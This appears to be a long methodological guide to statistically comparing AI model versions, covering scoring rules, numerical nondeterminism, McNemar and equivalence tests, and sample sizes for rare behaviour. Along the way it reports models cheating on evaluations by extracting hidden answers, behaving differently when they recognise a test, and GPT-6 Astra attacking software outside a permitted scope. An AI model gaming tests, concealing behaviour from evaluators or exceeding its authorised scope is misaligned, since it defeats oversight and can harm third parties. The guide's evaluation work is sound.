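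A setting with the same name may not mean the same thing in both versions. In the Standard harness, the test cost about $26,000 with Astra at maximum effort and almost $50,000 with no reasoning, so comparing versions at equal effort would differ from comparing them at equal cost. The same prompt may also not suit both versions. A hospital that has spent a year refining its prompt for the old version should do some tuning for the new one too, using cases it keeps out of the final test.

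### Scoring rules

A scoring rule can change a result as much as a harness can. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts:

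| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. A reader could therefore conclude from the same runs either that the model is unremarkable or that it is an enormous advance.

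The rule matters most when two versions cheat at different rates. Suppose an old version solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 2, while a new one solves 48 honestly and cheats on 15. The new version is 2 points behind if cheating counts as failure, 11 points ahead if it counts as success, and about 5 points ahead if testers leave out the cheating attempts (48 of 85 against 50 of 98).

Testers should choose the rule before they see any scores and report the cheating rate separately. METR believes prompts and the exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so both versions need the same instructions.

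Closing the loophole and running the task again is better where possible. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, after finding 11 answers the model had reached by unintended means. With the leaks removed, the model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, so marking all 11 as failures would have understated its ability.

### Requests that a different model answers

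With fallbacks such as the one from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a tester can send a request to one model and receive a response from another. The fallback model can also change. Anthropic's help page now lists Opus 5 as the fallback for blocked Fable 5 requests about biology and chemistry, so some responses to Fable 5 requests have come from a different model since June, whether or not Fable 5's weights have changed. Anthropic also redirects or blocks some requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so testers need to check for this with other models too.

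API customers get a refusal unless they set up a fallback. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the response names the model that finished it, and the usage record lists each model that took part. Testers should rely on the usage record, because after one switch the service may send later turns straight to the fallback model without marking them in the text. If a classifier intervenes partway through an answer, Opus 4.8 continues from Fable's unfinished text, so the answer contains text from both models.

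Fallbacks usually make two versions look more alike. Suppose Fable 5 would score 10 points above Opus 4.8 on a biology test, but safeguards send 80% of the questions, regardless of difficulty, to Opus 4.8. The measured gap would be only 2 points. Without a fallback, the blocked questions would count as failures, and Fable 5 would probably look much worse than the older model. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item, reports a ranking that disclosed the fallback, in which "Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8" finished four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That result is fair for the combination, but it may understate the gap between the two models.

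To compare what customers receive, testers should leave the fallback on and report how often it operated. To compare weights, they should analyze only the questions that both versions answered without the fallback, and report which topics this excludes. Testers should ask each question in a new conversation, because otherwise one blocked question can cause the fallback model to answer all the later ones.

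Some safeguards give no sign that a tester could record. Willison describes the protest over a policy that made Fable 5 give less effective help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Until then, someone testing the model on that kind of work could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a weakness in the model.

### Models that recognise a test

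A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about the evaluation environment. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see whether its behaviour changed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this sometimes increased misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend. But Sonnet 4.5 remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

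Suppression made Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects elsewhere, according to an Anthropic finding that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that its suspicion of a test may help it spot misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect real users.

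A difference in how often two versions recognise tests can distort a comparison even if their underlying behaviour is the same. Suppose both versions misbehave in 2% of the scenarios they recognise as tests and 10% of those they don't. If the old version recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. If the new version recognises 70%, its rate is 4.4%. The new version appears to misbehave about half as often, but both would misbehave 10% of the time in a deployment that neither mistakes for a test.

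Testers can count how often each version mentions that it may be in a test. If the rates differ, testers should report behaviour separately for responses with and without such a mention, and repeat the comparison with more realistic material. The hospital could use real past cases with the patients' details removed. These steps miss cases where the model recognises a test without saying so, and thezvi notes that Anthropic's technique affected spoken awareness more than unspoken awareness. Until there is a better method, if a new version misbehaves less but also recognises tests more often, that is weak evidence that it is safer.

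### Why answers vary at temperature zero

With the settings fixed, testers still have to measure how much each version's answers vary from run to run. Setting the temperature to zero makes the program pick the most probable token every time instead of drawing one at random, but answers can still differ because computers round their sums.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds back to 1 again.

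Servers process requests in batches, and a change in batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that this is often the main cause of run-to-run variation. The hardware may repeat a calculation exactly for a given batch, but a user's answer may still depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

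A tiny numerical difference can change which token a model chooses when two are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. The model chose a different word on each run, and the rest of its output followed from that word.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems from 2024, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16. The variation vanished in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. The 9.15-point figure is large partly because the set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Models that wrote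 out long reasoning varied more in length, and usually in accuracy, because small errors had more chances to change the text.

An overall score can hide much of this variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 25,282 benchmark items and then repeated the same command. About 330 items (1.31%) switched between right and wrong, but the switches in each direction almost cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed by only 0.02 points. With different serving software, different chips or one chip instead of eight, 2.4% to 2.8% of the items switched. If 2% of items switched between two model versions, that would therefore be little evidence that the models differ.

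Testers who run a model on their own computers can reduce the problem by using FP32, which Yuan and colleagues recommend for anyone who relies on a single run at temperature zero. Customers of a hosted model usually can't choose the precision, and they would gain little from testing at one the provider doesn't use. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that numerical error may matter at higher temperatures too, because it shifts the probabilities from which the program draws. Yuan and colleagues also recommend sampling several times at a normal temperature and reporting the average with its error, which is more generally useful than switching to FP32.

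### The same-against-same test

Testers can measure the total run-to-run variation by comparing a version with itself. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use this comparison in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. Because two answers from the same version would probably differ anyway, they collect many answers and test whether the similarity between versions differs from the similarity within one version by more than chance would explain.

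A same-against-same test checks the whole procedure for false alarms. Testers run one version twice, label one run "old" and the other "new", and compare them using the procedure's prompts, grading and statistics. Because the model is the same, any verdict of "different" is a false alarm. If the procedure is designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, 40 separate trials should produce about 2 false alarms, and would produce 6 or more only about 1.4% of the time. Testers who get 6 should suspect that the procedure underestimates the variation, and correct it before comparing the real versions.

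The two runs need to differ in every incidental way that the real comparison will. If the old and new versions will run on different chips, a repeat on the same chips will understate the variation. In the experiment by Kübler and colleagues, such a repeat would have shown only about half the churn. Two runs on one afternoon also won't show how much results vary between March and June. It is better to alternate requests to the two versions over the same few days, so that both run under similar conditions.

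If forty complete runs cost too much, testers can do ten, which give five pairs with no data in common. The 45 possible pairs among those ten runs overlap, so testers should not treat them as independent. Testers should also repeat some runs with the new version, since it may vary more than the old one.

A low false-alarm rate is necessary but not enough, because a procedure that always returned "same" would never raise a false alarm. Testers should also check that the procedure can detect a known difference. The hospital could take a second run of the old version, insert dosage errors into an extra 2% of the summaries (twice its margin), and measure how often the procedure detects the difference.

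### Separating the sources of variation

If a version varies too much, testers need to know why, because each source has a different remedy.

| Source | How to isolate it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Repeat each prompt under the same serving conditions | Take more samples per item |
| Choice of items | See how far results differ between items, after allowing for sampling | Use more items |
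| Serving | Repeat the test on different days, routes or hardware | Spread the test over several days and alternate the versions |
| Automated judge | Grade the same stored responses twice | Fix the judge's version and average several gradings |

Variation from serving is the hardest to average away because it can affect every response on a given day. If a typical day shifts the score by half a point, asking 10,000 more questions that day won't remove that shift, but averaging scores from four separate days would cut the typical error from this source to about a quarter of a point. This works only if the shifts are unrelated from day to day, so a lasting fault in the service would not average out.

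An automated judge is usually a language model itself, with the same numerical problems. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists automated judging among the practices that wrongly rely on output being fixed at temperature zero. A judge's random mistakes tend to hide real differences. If a judge reverses 5% of all grades at random, true scores of 70% and 80% become 68% and 77% on average, so the 10-point gap shrinks to 9.

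Consistent grading mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. A judge biased toward long answers will favour a wordier version every time, so grading the responses again won't reveal the bias. Testers should hide the version names from the judge and have people grade a sample from each version.

### What more samples and more items buy

For a single item, the standard error of the estimated success rate is

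SE = √(p(1 − p) / k)

where p is the probability of a correct answer and k is the number of independent samples. If a model answers an item correctly with probability 0.7 and testers sample it 10 times, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.145. Seven correct answers out of 10 are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Forty samples would halve the standard error to 0.072. A fall from seven correct answers to five on one question is therefore poor evidence that a new version is worse at it.

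Most decisions depend on an average over many items, which has two sources of error. The model's answers to each item vary, and the items themselves are only a selection from all those the testers could have used. With n items and k samples of each, the standard error is

SE = √(B / n + W / (nk))

where B is the variance of the true success rates between items and W is the average variance of the answers within an item. For example, suppose the average success rate is 70% and the rates of individual items have a standard deviation of 30 points. Then B is 0.3² = 0.09. The total variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.12 for W.

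| Items | Samples per item | Total responses | Error for new items of the same kind | Error for these items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |

The fourth column applies when the hospital wants to know how the model will do on future patients. For that purpose, 1,000 responses give a much more precise estimate if they come from 1,000 different cases than from 10 attempts at each of 100. Repeating the same 100 cases can't bring the error below 3 points, no matter how many times it is done. Treating 10 answers to each of 100 cases as 1,000 independent results would understate the error as 1.4 points when it is really 3.2.

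The last column applies when the testers care only about the items being tested, such as a fixed list of critical prescriptions. The choice of items then adds no error, and extra samples are as useful as extra items. A comparison of two versions usually falls between the columns. If both versions answer the same items, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, but the new version may still improve on some kinds of item and decline on others.

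Testers can also save money by dropping questions whose results never change. Kübler and colleagues ran one model 10 times on 12,032 questions, with a little randomness, and found that 5,604 were either always right or always wrong. They recommend removing these when the only aim is to detect damage from compressing a model. But when they tested a heavily compressed copy, the questions they proposed to drop contained 356 of its 2,472 switches, or 14%. A retrained model could differ from its predecessor on many more of them, so testers of new versions should be more cautious about removing them.

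Even when the decision depends only on accuracy, some items need at least two samples, because a single run cannot show how consistent a version is. Suppose one version has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest. Both score 70% on average, but two runs of the first version would agree on whether an answer was right for only about 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²), while two runs of the second would agree on all of them. A hospital could find the questions the second version fails on and work around them, but with the first version it could never be sure which answers to check. Switching from the second version to the first could therefore be a material change for the hospital, even if the score stayed the same.

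## Test whether scores and behaviour rates differ

Once testers know how much each version varies from run to run, they can compare the two versions. They can detect smaller differences with the same number of items if they compare the answers item by item rather than subtracting one average score from the other. The difference between averages doesn't show which items changed.

### Paired answers and McNemar's test

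Suppose an old and a new version each answer the same 1,000 items once, with these invented results:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy on the 1,000 items rises from 80% to 82%. The new version gets 70 items right that the old one got wrong, and 50 wrong that the old one got right, so churn, the share of items on which behaviour changed in either direction, is 12%.

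The statistician McNemar pointed out in 1947 that only the changed items help to decide whether two such percentages differ. If the versions are equally accurate, a changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the 120 changes should look like 120 tosses of a fair coin. The exact form of McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 70:

p = 2 × P(X ≤ 50) ≈ 0.08

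Here X is the number of heads in 120 tosses, and the factor of 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. Equally accurate versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 5%, so this result is not significant.

Testers also need to know how large the gain could be. With b losses, c gains and N items, the estimated gain is (c − b) / N, and its standard error is

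SE = √(b + c − (c − b)² / N) / N

In the example, the standard error is √(120 − 0.4) / 1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. If the testers had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as independent, the standard error would have been 1.75 points and the interval would have run from −0.9 to 4.9 points.

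Testers cannot pair results using published averages, because pairing requires each version's result on every item. Published averages can also leave it unclear which version was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

If testers sample each item several times, they can calculate the difference in success rate for each item and average those differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N. For scores that are not simply right or wrong, such as marks out of 10, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. In a paired permutation test, a computer swaps the two versions' scores on randomly chosen items, recalculates the average difference and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share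 of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

### Showing that a difference is immaterial

A p-value of 0.08 does not show that the two versions are the same. If the new version really were 2 points better and churn were 12%, a test with 1,000 items would reach significance only about 45% of the time.

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on safety tests with images, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". That may be correct, but such wording causes confusion, and readers also need the confidence interval to know how large a regression the test could have missed.

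To show that a difference is immaterial, testers use an equivalence test. They assume at first that the difference is larger than a margin they fixed beforehand, then look for evidence against that assumption. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether the new version could be better by more than the margin, and the other whether it could be worse by more than that. The versions pass both tests if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

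In the example, the interval from 0.2 to 3.8 points lies inside a margin of 5 points, so the testers can call the versions equivalent at that margin. The interval extends beyond a margin of 3 points, so they have shown neither equivalence at 3 points nor a difference larger than 3 points, and should report the result as inconclusive.

The 90% interval also excludes zero, even though the p-value of 0.08 is not significant, because the interval uses a looser standard. It corresponds to a two-sided test at the 10% level, and 0.08 is below 0.10.

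More items can settle both questions, and the answers need not point the same way. The table keeps the proportions of the example and changes only the size of the test:

| Items | Lost / gained | McNemar p-value | 90% interval for the gain | Equivalent at 5 points? | Equivalent at 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 / 7 | 0.77 | −3.7 to 7.7 points | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 50 / 70 | 0.08 | 0.2 to 3.8 points | Yes | Not shown |
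| 10,000 | 500 / 700 | Below 0.0001 | 1.4 to 2.6 points | Yes | Yes |

With 10,000 items, the new version is clearly more accurate, but the difference is immaterial at a margin of 3 points. With a margin of 1 point, the same difference would be material, because the whole interval lies above 1.

A user who is concerned only about losses, such as the hospital with its one-sided margins, can check just the lower end of the interval. Here it is above zero, so the new version passes no matter how small a loss the user will accept.

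Testers can estimate beforehand how many items they will need. If the versions are in fact equally accurate, the number that gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence is roughly

N ≈ 8.6 × churn / margin²

With 12% churn, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,150 items and a margin of 1 point about 10,300. Churn of 4% would cut both numbers to a third. Testers can roughly estimate churn with a pilot test.

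A margin in percentage points makes sense only if the items resemble the cases the user cares about. If the testers in the example deleted the 880 items on which the versions agreed, McNemar's p-value would stay the same, but the gain would rise from 2 points to almost 17 (20 of 120). Testers who drop unchanging items to save money therefore cannot compare the result with a margin the hospital set for its ordinary patients.

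### Combining several benchmarks

At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Kübler and colleagues presented a way to test whether compressing a model had made it worse. Compression stores some of a model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. They use a one-sided version of McNemar's exact test, which counts only losses as evidence of a difference. It is more sensitive to damage than the two-sided version, but it cannot detect improvements. In the example above, the one-sided p-value for damage would be about 0.97.

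With several benchmarks, one of them may get worse while the others stay the same. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways of combining the results:

- The **pooled test** adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and treats them as one large test. It works best when the damage is widespread.
- The **max-drop test** picks the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a fall, then uses simulated coin tosses to find how often chance alone would produce a worst result at least as bad. It works best when the damage is confined to one benchmark.
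- **Fisher's method** computes a p-value for each benchmark and adds up their logarithms, as −2 × Σ ln(pᵢ). It is a compromise between the other two, and several moderately low p-values can produce a significant total.

They tried the tests on compressed copies of two of Meta's Llama models. The smaller Llama has 8 billion weights and the larger one 70 billion. Each row compares a compressed copy with its original:

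| Model and what was compressed | Fall in accuracy | Churn | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, weights to 4 bits | 1.73 points | 12.6% | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| 8B, working memory to 8 bits | 0.79 points | 9.0% | Below 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 8B, FP8 copy (8-bit) | −0.04 points | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, weights to 8 bits | 0.11 points | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
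| 70B, working memory to 8 bits | 0.29 points | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The second and third rows have almost the same churn, but only one of the two copies clearly got worse. Dutta and colleagues proposed judging compressed models by their churn in 2024, but these results are a good argument against relying on churn alone. In the fourth row, the pooled test missed a fall that the other two tests detected, which suggests the damage was concentrated in part of the suite.

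Kübler and colleagues say that their tests can "confidently" attribute a fall of 0.3% to real damage, but the evidence for this, in the last row, is weaker than "confidently" suggests. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%. In their simulations the actual rate was usually lower. To guarantee a rate below 5%, testers would need at least one p-value below 1.67%, and the lowest in the last row is 2.5%. The much smaller fall in the fourth row would meet this stricter rule.

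Testers should investigate the cause of a significant difference. For example, a 4-bit copy of the larger Llama scored 18%, while the original scored 57%. The drop was much smaller when Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the copy with different serving software, so they suspected a bug in the software they had used first.

### Churn and negative flips

Items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are called "negative flips", and they matter most to people who relied on the old answers. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reviews earlier work on them. Yan and colleagues studied them in 2021, and Echterhoff and colleagues studied them in language models in 2024. Echterhoff's group also proposed an adapter, trained to make an updated model more compatible with the old one, that reduced negative flips by up to 40%. The invented example has 50 negative flips, so a user loses one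 in 16 of the previously correct answers, even though the new version is more accurate overall.

A count of flips from single runs mixes real changes with run-to-run variation. Cacioli tried to separate them with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, a pair from Alibaba. All four models have 7 or 8 billion weights. Each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions 10 times at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, the index is

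RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

where p_new and p_old are the shares of correct answers and S_diff is an estimate of the typical measurement error in their difference. Cacioli counted a change as reliable if the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96. In practice, a change of 2 correct answers out of 10 was enough for either pair.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average accuracy | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
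| Questions with a reliable change | 21% | 28% |
| Reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Subject in which losses outnumbered gains | Physics | Law |

A student who switched to Llama 3.1 because of its higher average could therefore have received worse help with physics. The variation between subjects is the most useful finding for testers, because it is a reason to report results by subject as well as overall.

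For the Llama pair only, Cacioli also compared the index with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 questions with a reliable change (42%). They also flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83 (25%) had no reliable change. That 25% is a share of the flagged questions, not of the unchanged ones as the abstract states. The two methods used different temperatures, so some of the disagreement may come from that difference rather than from errors in the single runs.

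The churn figures need caution because Cacioli used one value of S_diff for every question when comparing a pair of versions, although chance has more effect on questions that a model gets right about half the time. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores out of 10 would still differ by 2 or more about half the time, and each of those differences would count as reliable under the index. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification and reports that using separate errors for different levels of difficulty classified even more changes as reliable.

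He also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes in each direction could arise by chance. Qwen's 254 deteriorations were below the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, which was 299. The paper's counts for Llama are inconsistent. The churn of 21% corresponds to 426 questions, but the comparison with the shuffled results uses 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591. If 426 is right, about 220 questions improved and 206 deteriorated, and neither number exceeds the threshold of 229 from shuffling.

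More than half the questions for each pair could not show a change, because both versions always got them right or both always got them wrong. Cacioli excluded these from part of the analysis. Llama improved on 34% of the remaining questions and got worse on 28%, while Qwen improved on 47% and got worse on 39%. These larger percentages apply only to questions of intermediate difficulty. The study doesn't establish how much churn to expect in much larger models.

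A same-against-same test, which compares two sets of runs from the old version, gives a safer measure of churn. If 9% of items change in that test and 21% change between versions, the excess is good evidence of real change. Testers should also avoid choosing items according to the old version's results. Among questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 2 times out of 10, scores rose on 163 and fell on none. Some of that is inevitable, since low scores have little room to fall and some were low by bad luck.

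### Agreement beyond chance

The two versions in the invented example agree on whether an item is right or wrong 88% of the time. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would also agree often, because both are usually right. Their expected agreement is

0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.692

Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this, as a share of the largest possible excess:

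κ = (0.88 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Whether 0.61 is low for a new version depends on how well two runs of the old version agree. If they agreed on 95% of items, both with 80% accuracy, their kappa would be 0.84. The new version would then differ from the old one noticeably more than the two old runs differ from each other.

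If testers record only whether each answer is right or wrong, kappa counts two different wrong answers as agreement, even if one version chooses ten times the correct dose of a drug and the other chooses half of it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a refinement called CAPA, which takes account of the probabilities that the models assign to the different answers. Its appendix adapts CAPA to tests that provide only the chosen answer, and to groups of more than two models. The paper also finds that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike and that training models to follow instructions strengthens this trend, so two models that make similar mistakes may not share an ancestor.

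### How many tests rare behaviour needs

Many of the traits that matter most are rare. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, testers need roughly this many independent prompts for each version:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Old rate | New rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | About 290 |
| 2% | 5% | About 590 |
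| 2% | 3% | About 3,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

Testing for the hospital's margin for omitted allergies, shown in the last row, would take almost a year's worth of discharge summaries. The hospital can use a smaller sample by testing only patients who have allergies. If one patient in ten has an allergy, rates of 0.1% and 0.2% among all patients are rates of 1% and 2% among patients with allergies, and the test needs about 2,300 of those cases for each version.

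A model may still exhibit a behaviour even if a test finds no instances of it. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no instances in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so seeing no instances rules out rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3/n. If neither version misbehaves in 300 trials, one could still have a true rate of 0.1% and the other 0.9%.

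Published comparisons often use too few runs to establish the differences they report. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all three had about 475 independent runs, the fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would have a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 7 percentage points. Reliably detecting a real difference of 2.7 points would take about 2,400 runs for each model, so these rates are not enough to tell whether OpenAI's models had started to cheat less.

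### A large difference, and its opposite

AISI found a much larger difference in September 2026, when it tested whether models would attack software outside the permitted scope of a cybersecurity exercise. The whole exercise was simulated, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious stage in 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. GPT-5.5 never reached it, but was tested on fewer scenarios. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two figures as 29.2% and 6.3%.

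The main comparison used 90 scenarios, and AISI ran each one five times, which makes about 450 runs per model. Those runs are not independent, because a scenario that tempts a model once will probably tempt it again. If m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, n runs provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, the 450 runs count in full, and the 95% interval for the gap of 22.9 points is about 18 to 28. In the worst case, all five runs of a scenario always have the same outcome. The 450 runs then count as only 90, and the interval widens to about 12 to 34. The difference is too large for chance to explain under either assumption.

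The rate depends heavily on the wording of the task. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour in Astra and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. They kept those ten scenarios out of the main comparison, which would otherwise have been biased against Astra.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later reported results for all 100 scenarios and eight models. The rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were 32% and 7%, close to the earlier ones. The rate fell from 60% for Claude Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. These two models obviously differ, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment, as the later Anthropic models more often recognised that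 they were in a test of their conduct. Astra's rate may be distorted in the other direction. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, which may have made it more willing to attack.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. If the two models attempted the same number of tasks and did not differ, each of the 107 flags was equally likely to belong to either model. The coin-toss calculation from McNemar's test then gives a p-value of about 0.0002, so chance is an unlikely explanation here too.

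The two findings are compatible because the tests measured behaviour in different circumstances. OpenAI used coding tasks like its employees' everyday work, and Astra received about 6 serious flags per 10,000 tasks. AISI used difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and designed its scenarios to make the behaviour likely. A company that wants help with ordinary programming should give more weight to OpenAI's result, although OpenAI has a stake in it. A company that plans to leave the model alone with hard security problems should worry about AISI's. Socket also points out that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, even though it had fewer flags in total.

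### Correcting for many tests

Testers who examine many traits will probably find some differences by chance. If they test 20 independent traits with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, and the models don't really differ on any of them, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 traits each p-value has to be below 0.25%. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is no more than 5% × k/m, and accepts the differences with the k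 smallest p-values.

Suppose five traits have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.6. One difference is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg, the most lenient, suits a first search, where testers will check each finding with new data. Holm's method suits a final verdict that would be wrong if even one difference were false.

Equivalence tests don't need a correction for multiple comparisons if the hospital accepts a new version only when it passes on every trait, because a version that is materially worse on one trait has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that trait. However, requiring a pass on every trait raises the risk of rejecting a good version. If a truly equivalent version has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing them all. Testers can reduce this risk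 by using more items for each trait.

Checking the results repeatedly also produces false alarms. A tester who checks after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as p falls below 5% has a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of items in advance or using a sequential method with a stricter threshold at each check. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough, regardless of the result, is less risky. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

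### Benchmarks that are too easy

If both versions get almost everything right, the benchmark is saturated and their scores can hardly differ. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that reached the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test clearly separates Sol from its successors but doesn't show which Astra is better. Perfect scores on so few runs are compatible with true success rates as low as about 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two versions could still differ considerably.

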